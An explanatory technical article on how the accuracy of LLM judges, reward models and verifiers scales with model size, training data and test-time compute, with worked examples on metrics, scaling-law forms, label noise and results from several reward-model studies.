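# How the Accuracy of LLM Judges and Reward Models Scales with Model Size and Test-Time Compute

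## What do judges, reward models and verifiers do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Large language models now check much of the work that other language models produce. A *verifier* is a model that decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. The *generator* is the model that wrote the answers. Developers use verifiers to grade open-ended tests, to choose among several attempts at a problem, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator is called the *policy*.

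Some verifiers, called *LLM judges*, give a verdict in words, while others, called *reward models*, give a score. Users of both inherit the verifier's mistakes, so it matters how often the verifier is right and whether a bigger model or more test-time compute makes it right more often. The loss of ordinary language models falls smoothly and predictably with size, but it is less obvious that the accuracy of verifiers should improve in the same way.

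### One wrong solution, four verifiers

A word problem shows how the main types differ. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, along with Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so he spends $26 on streaming and saves $34. A generator overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and answered $42. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave this incorrect solution to two verifiers they had trained. The problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.

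To make a *scalar reward model*, developers take an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that has a single output. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues got the same effect by mapping the value of one reserved token to the range from 0 to 1. The model reads the problem and the solution in one pass and returns one number, with no explanation. It gave Tim's wrong solution a score of 0.999, which is close to certainty that $42 is right.

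A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model that follows the user's written instructions and replies in text, with no special training. *Generative Verifiers* uses a prompt that describes the model as a math teacher, with instructions to check the solution step by step and end with "Yes" or "No". On Tim's problem, a good reply might include the fact that the bundle contains two services and end in "No", while a poor one might restate the arithmetic and end in "Yes".

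A *generative reward model* also writes text, but it has been trained specifically to evaluate answers. The one in this experiment learned from worked critiques that another model wrote with access to a correct solution. It went through Tim's solution line by line, marked the third step as wrong, recomputed the bundle at $16 and answered "No". The solution's score was the probability the model gave to the word "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled critiques. This came to 0.0015.

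This example was chosen to show the method at its best, and a written critique is weaker evidence than it looks. On another problem, the same verifier correctly rejected a wrong solution, but its critique marked a sound step as an error and then arrived at the same total it had just called wrong.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. The experiment did not include one, so the scores in this example are invented. Such a model might give Tim's solution 0.99 for "Tim pays $60 for cable", 0.98 for the price of Netflix and 0.05 for the $8 bundle. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplied the step scores to get one score for the whole solution. Here the product of the first three scores is about 0.05, and later steps cannot raise it.

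These types overlap. "Process" describes what the verifier scores, while "scalar" and "generative" describe the form of its output. *ScalePRM* (2025) combines process scoring with generative output in a model that writes a short rationale before its verdict on each step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, add a semi-scalar type, which writes a critique and then outputs a number. They also separate verifiers that score one answer at a time from those that only compare answers. A verifier that only compares answers can't judge Tim's solution without a second one. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, list about forty designs, including fixed rules and formal logic. A rule that matches strings may reject "120 minutes" when the answer key has "2 hours", which is one reason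 to use a model instead.

### Counting right verdicts

A verifier that marks answers as correct or incorrect can be tested on answers whose correctness is already known. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two. A verifier that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 1, a true negative rate of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as expected from random guessing. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses all three measures. It counts a reply as half an acceptance when the verifier reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, so frequent unfinished replies move a verifier's balanced accuracy towards 0.5.

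Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when one kind of answer is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations (the "positive" case). Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. A judge that never flagged anything would have a higher plain accuracy than either, at 0.917.

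A good reason to prefer balanced accuracy is that it determines how much a judge shrinks the gap between two models' rates of misbehavior. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1), which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, the measured gap will average about 6.1 points with judge A and about 4.9 with judge B.

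Many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) and recall (the true positive rate). F1 ignores items that a judge correctly leaves unflagged, and it can hide whether the judge makes more false positives or false negatives. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges and found large differences in false positive and false negative rates between judges with similar F1 scores.

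*ProcessBench* (2024), a well-known test of process checking, uses the name F1 for a different measure. The verifier is given a step-by-step solution and must find the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. The test covers only the earliest error because later steps may follow validly from a false premise, and people disagree about whether to call such steps correct. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on wrong solutions and the accuracy on correct ones (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). This mean is low if either accuracy is low. One process reward model recognized 95% of the correct solutions to a set of olympiad-level problems but located the error in only 4% of the wrong ones. Its F1 was 7.7 out of 100, where a simple average would have been 49.5.

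*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of answer pairs in which the verifier prefers the better answer. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. Every pair contains one better and one worse answer, so the imbalance that distorts plain accuracy cannot occur.

### Best-of-N

Users often care less about a verifier's verdicts than about how much those verdicts improve the final answers. In *best-of-N*, the generator writes N answers to the same problem, the verifier scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. In *Generative Verifiers*, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the GSM8K problems with a single attempt and 93.4% when the trained generative verifier chose among 16 attempts. The concept of a generation-verification gap is based on gains like this, which come from filtering a generator's answers through a verifier.

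A verifier can classify solutions accurately but still be poor at best-of-N selection. Suppose it scores every solution to an easy problem above 0.9 and every solution to a hard problem below 0.3. Most of its classifications may be right, since most solutions to easy problems are correct and most solutions to hard ones are wrong. Yet it may be no better than chance at picking a correct solution from eight attempts at the same problem.

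Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that *ProcessBench* and best-of-8 selection ranked two reward models in opposite orders. The models differed in how their training data was labeled. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, and Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 of them. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution eight times from each step and counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. These labels are wrong when the model recovers from a bad step or reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. On *ProcessBench*, the reward model trained on automatic labels had an average F1 of 40.1, against 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. In best-of-8, the model trained on automatic labels chose correctly 65.9% of the time over seven benchmarks, against 64.9%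 for the one trained on human labels. Neither beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

This is partly because best-of-N evaluation grades only the final answer, so accepting a solution with flawed reasoning doesn't lower a verifier's score if the answer is right.

### Loss and accuracy

Preference data usually come as pairs, with a label that says which answer people preferred. To train a scalar reward model on them, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

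P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(score of first − score of second), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The training loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer).

Only the difference between scores matters. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3.7 from such a model means little by itself. By contrast, the 0.999 for Tim's solution estimates the probability that the solution is correct, because that verifier was trained on single solutions marked correct or incorrect.

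Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a large study of how reward models scale, report this loss on their test sets. Pairwise accuracy asks only whether the difference has the right sign. The loss also depends on its size, and the two can move separately. Take four pairs and three imaginary reward models:

| Model | Lead of the better answer, pairs 1–3 | Lead of the better answer, pair 4 | Mean loss | Pairwise accuracy |
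|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | +0.5 each | −1.0 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Late in training | +2.0 each | −0.5 | 0.34 | 75% |
| A timid rival | +0.1 each | +0.1 | 0.64 | 100% |

The loss halves from the first row to the second, but the verdicts stay the same. The model has become more confident where it was already right and less confident where it was wrong. The other model, in the third row, ranks every pair correctly but has nearly twice the loss of the model in the second row. So a smooth curve for loss does not guarantee a smooth curve for accuracy, and most people who use a reward model to choose between answers care about accuracy.

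### What a scaling law looks like

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or accuracy from its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of language models falls as a power of each of these, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The usual form is

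L = a·N^(−b) + floor,

where N is the quantity that grows, a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. The floor is the loss that remains however large N becomes. For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text, the part of the next word that nobody could predict. For a reward model trained on human preferences, a comparable floor would come from people who disagree with one another.

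If you subtract the floor and plot the rest of the loss on logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as much of the resource, which is about 10 times as much when b is 0.3 and 1,024 times as much when b is 0.1.

The floor is also the hardest part of the curve to estimate. Suppose the true curve is 0.3·N^(−0.3) + 0.2, with N in billions of parameters, and the curve is fitted to models from 1 to 64 billion. A curve with no floor, 0.5·N^(−0.134), stays within 0.02 of the true one over that range. At 4,096 billion, the true curve gives 0.22 and the one with no floor gives 0.16. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes the general point that the fitted floor and shape trade off against each other, so the fit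 does not measure the true floor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on models outside the fitted range, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

Accuracy requires other formulas, the simplest of which is log-linear, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. This pattern cannot hold over a wide range of compute, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and random guessing scores 50% on a pairwise test.

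An S-shaped curve can stay within both limits. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) use one such curve, −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy to (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score is 1. They rejected a plain power law because it always bends the same way, whereas accuracy on some benchmarks rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

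Here are the two forms side by side for a hypothetical pairwise judge that starts at 75% accuracy. The straight line gains 8 points per tenfold increase, and the S-curve has α = 0.2.

| Compute, relative to the start | Log-linear | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59% | 58.8% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 75% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82.3% |
| 100 | 91% | 87.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | 107% | 94.8% |

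The columns agree to within a point over the first thousandfold range, which is too close for an ordinary experiment to tell them apart. Beyond that range they diverge, and the straight line eventually predicts impossible values. A study that reports a good log-linear fit may therefore have measured only the middle of an S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-curves to smaller training runs and used them to predict the benchmark results of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The benchmarks test question answering, mathematics and coding, but not judging. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) replaced an unbounded formula with a bounded logistic one for models that read images and text. This kept every prediction between 0 and 1 and changed the typical error by at most 0.12 points within the range of the data.

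### The ceiling that wrong labels impose

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The judge gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, since with two possible verdicts they then agree. Its measured accuracy is

0.95·0.95 + 0.05·0.05 = 0.905.

If a judge's true accuracy is p and a share e of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is e + p·(1 − 2e). With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%. A judge that improves from 95% to 99% true accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its measured score only rises from 90.5% to 94.1%. Measured accuracy therefore levels off well below 100%, and a scaling law fitted to it will count the labelers' mistakes as part of the judge's minimum error rate.

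That calculation depends on the errors falling at random. The judge would score 100% if it erred on exactly the items where the labels are wrong, and 90% if the two sets of errors never overlapped. The first case is plausible when the labelers and the judge share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers. A score above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign that the judge may share the labelers' errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a speech dataset, puts the accuracy of its own labels at about 97.1% and notes that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labelers' errors.

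Tests of verifiers introduce such errors when they label solutions by their final answers, because they mark flawed reasoning as correct if it reaches the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own automatic grading. If a verifier rejects such a solution for its bad logic, the test counts the rejection as a mistake.

### What grows

In the formulas above, N or C stood for the quantity being scaled, which for verifiers can be several things. The most common choice is the total number of parameters. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only some of its parts, so it may hold 600 billion parameters but use only 40 billion, its *active* parameters, on any one token. Zhao and Ren count active parameters because these determine how much compute each token takes. *Training compute* depends on both size and data, so it can differ greatly between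 two models of equal size. For an ordinary dense model, it is roughly 6 operations per parameter per training token. Reward models can also be trained on more *preference pairs* without changing the model's size.

The remaining quantities are set at test time, when the verifier is in use. A judge can write more *reasoning tokens* before its verdict, or it can make *several judgments*, which the user combines by averaging the scores or taking a vote. Liu and colleagues test repeated judgments as an alternative to a larger model, comparing up to 32 judgments by a 27-billion-parameter model with single judgments by models of up to 671 billion parameters. Repetition usually doesn't help scalar reward models, because the same input produces the same score each time.

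A judge can have fewer parameters than a reward model but use much more compute, which a chart of accuracy against parameter count would not show. Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. A scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 140 trillion operations to read a solution of 1,000 tokens. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads the same solution and writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 80 trillion. If it makes 32 such judgments, it uses about 18 times as much compute as the reward model.

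## Does a reward model's test loss fall predictably as the model grows?

Scalar reward models are the easiest verifiers to fit a scaling law to, because developers can train them at several sizes on the same data. Researchers have fitted such laws since at least 2022, first for accuracy and later for loss. Some of the fits are very close, but they cover narrow ranges, and better training data can improve a reward model's accuracy more than a tenfold increase in size.

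### A formula for accuracy from 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a language model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful one. The researchers then trained scalar reward models to predict these choices. They used seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Every model saw each comparison only once, so its accuracy partway through training also gave a sense of what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the helpfulness data, they found that this formula was a rough fit:

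accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/(8·10^4)),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore be right 72% of the time.

The formula omits the base of the logarithm, but it must be the natural logarithm, because another equation in the same paper gives (log 10)/400 as about 1/174. Doubling the parameters therefore adds 0.007 × 0.693, or about half a percentage point, and doubling the data adds about one point. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, so a 4,000-fold increase in size adds less than six points. Matching the effect of doubling the data would take about 4.4 times as many parameters.

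At half a point per doubling in model size, the formula would not reach 100% accuracy until about 10^28 parameters, but noise in the labels would limit accuracy much sooner. Accuracy is measured as agreement with the crowdworkers, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The reward models agreed with them more often because they had learned from the crowdworkers' choices.

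The formula also did not hold on other data. When Bai and colleagues mixed in comparisons from conversations where crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, the trends became less regular. On an older set of human preferences between summaries, they could not find a simple formula. The learning curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. If so, the shape of the curve depends on the model that generates the text as well as on the reward model.

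### Fifteen million forum votes

Three years later, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, repeated the experiment with about a hundred times as many comparisons. They collected 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair contains two replies to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass over these pairs and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve other test sets. The results differed by type of test.

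In the three adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but contains a planted error, leaves something out or does not address the question. On these tests, the loss of all three models fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

The six objective tests, whose questions have known right answers, cover programming, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. The 1.5B model learned nothing useful for any of them. The 7B model improved a little on a test of short Python programs and a test of instruction following, but its loss rose on harder tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72B model improved consistently on all six.

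The three subjective tests use votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators and verdicts by GPT-4. The loss on these tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, with no notable difference between the 7B and 72B models.

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason for the subjective results. They measured each answer's length and its numbers of Markdown lists, headings and bold passages, then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human label from these features and the reward model's score. This adjusts for the labelers' taste in style, so a model is no longer penalized for ignoring it. The correction hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, but it changed those for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 a lot, and by more for larger models and longer training. With the correction, the 72B model beat the 7B model except on GPT-4's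 verdicts, where it was still slightly behind. More training data still brought no improvement, which the researchers leave as an open question.

The training runs suggest why style matters more as models grow. Early on, a model chose correctly 82% of the time when the better reply was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy on the longer replies stayed about the same during training, while accuracy on the shorter ones rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' verdicts also correlated more strongly with length than the human votes did, but this gap shrank with model size and training. So a bigger reward model relies less on length, and this improvement can look like a lack of progress on a test whose labelers like long answers.

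A best-of-256 experiment fits this explanation. The researchers used the reward models to choose among 256 answers from a smaller Qwen model, then scored the picks on two benchmarks that use an LLM judge. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, and scores there kept rising until the reward model had trained on 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed only to pick the answer people would prefer, and the 72B reward model did best there after 0.6 million pairs.

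These results are good evidence that model size matters for objective tests, but they don't establish a power law in the number of parameters. The power laws describe how test loss changes with the amount of training data at a fixed model size. The results cover only three model sizes, and a power law with a floor has three adjustable constants, so it can exactly fit any three points that fall and level off. Testing such a fit would require at least a fourth size.

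Even as the training data increased, the loss did not fall entirely smoothly. At about 12.6 million pairs, the 72B model's training loss suddenly dropped, and the gradients used to update it briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model found a more general way to represent preferences. A curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop.

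### A power law in parameters

The clearest scaling law for model size comes from POLAR, a method for training reward models mostly without human preferences. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to tell whether two texts come from the same language model.

To make a training example, they take the opening of a document and have one language model write two continuations, A1 and A2. A different language model writes a third, B1. The reward model reads the opening with A1 as a reference and gives a score to each of the other two. Its loss is

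loss = −log sigmoid(score of A2 given A1 − score of B1 given A1).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with shared authorship in place of human preference. No one has to label the data, so the training set can be very large. The full set has 3.6 trillion tokens, written by 184 language models and intermediate checkpoints. The researchers then fine-tune the reward model on 150,000 examples in which people ranked three answers. To score a new answer, the reward model needs a reference answer to compare it with.

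For the scaling experiment, they trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. The fits for parameters N and training compute C were

L = 0.9·N^(−0.0425), with R² = 0.989, and

L = 2.4·C^(−0.0342), with R² = 0.991.

R² is the share of the variation in the measured losses that the curve accounts for, so both fits are nearly perfect. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9% and doubling the compute lowers it by 2.3%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 in parameters for the loss of ordinary language models, which means a 5.1% reduction per doubling. If N counts single parameters, POLAR's loss falls from 0.42 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. A model that could not tell the authors apart would have a loss of 0.69.

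The fit includes no minimum loss, although the task must have one, because two language models sometimes write nearly the same continuation and no reader could then tell which model wrote which. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that a scaling law is only a local description of the data.

A high R² does not rule out a floor. For example, the curve 0.3 + 2.8·N^(−0.176) levels off at 0.3, but it agrees with the published curve at both ends of the range and differs by at most 0.003 in between. If five evenly spaced models lay exactly on the published curve, the curve with the floor would fit them with an R² of 0.99. The two curves differ more at a trillion parameters, where the published curve gives a loss of 0.28 and the curve with the floor gives 0.32.

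In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fitted a log-linear formula to 16 training runs with an R² of 95%. They similarly caution that the formula is a summary of a sparse grid, not a prediction for new sizes.

### Why the loss is easier to fit than accuracy

POLAR's loss is about as easy to fit as a verifier's loss can be. The researchers know which model wrote each text, so the labels don't have the noise or the ceiling of human preferences.

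The validation texts also come from the same process as the training texts. A judging benchmark requires the model to apply what it learned to new kinds of questions and to other people's standards. In the forum experiment, accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs improved with both model size and data, while the losses on outside tests followed three different trends.

Accuracy is also a coarser measure than loss, since it changes only when a verdict flips. On a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a gain of half a point per doubling, as in the 2022 formula, could easily go undetected.

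Dou and colleagues built full versions of their reward model with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. By their formula, the larger model's loss should be about 6% lower. The two performed about equally well on tests of human preference, with a gap of only 1.3 points on science and engineering questions. Models trained only on the human rankings, without the authorship training, were also competitive on these tests. The 7B model was better for training policies, and the researchers conclude that the preference tests miss some of what a reward model can do. This may be right, but the loss that follows a power law is still a poor guide to accuracy on those tests.

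### Small models with better data

All of these fits leave out the quality of the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. They are standard scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives their average score on seven benchmarks and their scores on two narrower tests. One is the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The other is the factuality part of RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four answers. The last row shows the best earlier open reward model.

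| Base model | Parameters | Average, seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | 54.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8 | 67.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 | 67.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| INF-ORM (earlier model) | 70B | 73.8 | 54.0 | 74.1 |

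The 1.7B model has a higher average than the earlier 70B model, which is about forty times its size, but better data does not make up for size on every task. On factuality, the 1.7B model is well behind the 70B model, and it takes 4 billion parameters to catch up. This seems reasonable, since storing facts takes parameters. Size also helps most when style favors the worse answer. Between 0.6B and 8B, the Qwen3 models gained 15 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and less than 2 on the easy part, where style favors the better answer. That agrees with the forum experiment, in which larger models relied less on length.

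The two families also show that a formula based only on parameter count can predict scores poorly. A log-linear trend fitted to the two smallest models in each family predicts 8B scores of 81.6 for Qwen3 and 81.4 for Llama, but the actual scores were 79.3 and 85.8. All of these models learned from the same 26 million pairs, so the difference comes from the underlying language models. Part of the difference may be due to the 8B Llama coming from a slightly different release than the two smaller ones.

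How the researchers selected the data matters more than how much they had. They started with public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples for each one. After every round, the researchers looked for new pairs that resembled the current reward model's mistakes. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

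In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8B model to beat the earlier 70B model. Liu and colleagues also swapped the better and worse answers in the pairs they had discarded and added those pairs back. This raised the 8B Llama model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels must have been wrong.

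Smaller experiments on the first round show that the quality came from human selection and the protocol annotators followed. The average rose by 2.3 points when people selected the data, but by only 0.1 when language models selected it without human examples. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those using the full protocol and its tools raised it to 74.2. That 3.2-point gain is about twice what the Qwen3 reward model gained by growing from 4B to 8B.

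More comparisons bring diminishing returns even when the labels are clean. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took all their labels from a single 70B reward model, and the benefit to a policy still grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The source of the training data matters as well as its labels. Before the main forum experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the model scored 76.7 with Stack Exchange data, 66.1 with Quora and 59.5 with Reddit. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 75.0.

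### When extra parameters pay

Size and data are not simply two separate sources of accuracy that add up. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three public preference datasets, both with and without the forum training first. These are the pairwise accuracies on solutions to competition mathematics problems:

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no forum training | 72B, no forum training | 7B, forum training | 72B, forum training |
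|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 71.0 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 71.8 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 83.0 |

Ten times as many parameters made almost no difference without the forum training, but with it the larger model was ahead by 3 to 6 points. The larger model probably already had the mathematical ability but needed more preference data to learn to use it for judging. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, the 72B model was ahead by 7 to 11 points even without the forum training. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, data mattered more than size. The 7B model with the largest dataset scored 66.2, while the 72B model with the smallest scored 64.8.

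Studies from 2026 found similar results. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests several training methods on Qwen3 and Llama models of different sizes. With a standard method, the 0.6B Qwen3 model scored 22.4 on RewardBench 2, about what random guessing would give, and the 1.7B model scored 28.7. Scores with the paper's own method, TCRM, rose steeply from 53.2 at 8B to 74.4 at 32B, but the 0.6B Skywork model had already scored 61.3 on the same benchmark. A method based on direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, beat TCRM at 0.6B and 1.7B but fell behind in larger models, so someone who tests only small models could pick the wrong method for a large one. The 8B Llama model again scored much higher than the 8B Qwen3 model, 68.1 against 53.2.

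The shape of the curve can also depend on the measure. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports on programming reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On RM-Bench they scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1, so the gains shrank as the models grew. When the same models picked the best of eight programs, the results were 38.2, 39.8 and 44.2, so the gains increased. The RM-Bench scores alone would therefore suggest much less benefit from a larger model than the best-of-eight results would.

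Training can make a reward model much better at judging matters of taste without changing its size. Raychev and colleagues trained generative reward models to predict which of two stories a 32B gold evaluator would prefer. An untrained 4B model agreed with the evaluator 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 83%. However, the evaluator is more consistent than a crowd of people, and it agreed with the original readers' votes only 79% of the time.

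Increasing a reward model's size helps least when the model must predict one person's preferences, which is the task *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests. The 7B InternLM2 reward model beat the 1.8B version in all three subject areas, but the 20B version did worse than the 7B in all three. On questions about society and culture, the 1.8B, 7B and 20B models scored 55.8, 75.0 and 67.1, respectively. A 1B Skywork model scored 67.9.

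## Do larger language models make more accurate judges?

Many people who need a judge prompt a general-purpose language model instead of training a reward model. The simplest way to try to improve such a judge is to switch to a larger model. In tests from 2025 and 2026, accuracy clearly improves with size up to a few billion parameters. Beyond about 30 billion, the benefit depends on the task. A larger model can still be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it is little better at predicting which of two acceptable answers people will prefer.

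### From 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 models, with no extra training, to choose the better of two answers to a request, and compared the choices with the labels for 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets. The table shows ten of the judges, with their accuracy on all pairs and on four of the datasets. JudgeBench and PPE Best-of-K include pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Arena contains votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and SHP contains votes by Reddit users.

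| Judge | Total parameters | All pairs | JudgeBench | PPE Best-of-K | Arena | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 47.9 | 48.1 | 50.1 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 59.3 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 63.8 | 81.2 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 66.7 | 80.5 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 70.8 | 88.3 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122B (10B active) | 69.0 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
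| Qwen3.5 | 397B (17B active) | 69.1 | 85.7 | 75.8 | 61.7 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 71.6 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7T | 69.8 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 60.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 72.7 | 93.5 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 59.6 |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on all pairs rises with each increase in size up to 27 billion parameters, then drops slightly. The two largest models are mixtures of experts, with far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Accuracy rises with the number of active parameters across all seven models, from 47.9% at 0.8 billion to 70.8% at 27 billion.

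That rule does not carry over to other families. One Gemma 4 model uses only 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, yet it scored 69.2%, about five points more than the 4B Qwen model. The eight judges with 24 to 32 billion parameters scored between 65.2% and 71.6%. Kimi K3 is about ninety times as large as the best of those eight, Gemma 4 31B, but scored only 1.1 points more. Google's previous model of similar size, Gemma 3 27B, scored 67.2%, so the new generation gained 4.4 points, four times Kimi K3's lead.

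Among the 15 judges with at least 24 billion parameters, total size barely predicts which will be more accurate. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 0.8 points for each tenfold increase in total size and accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

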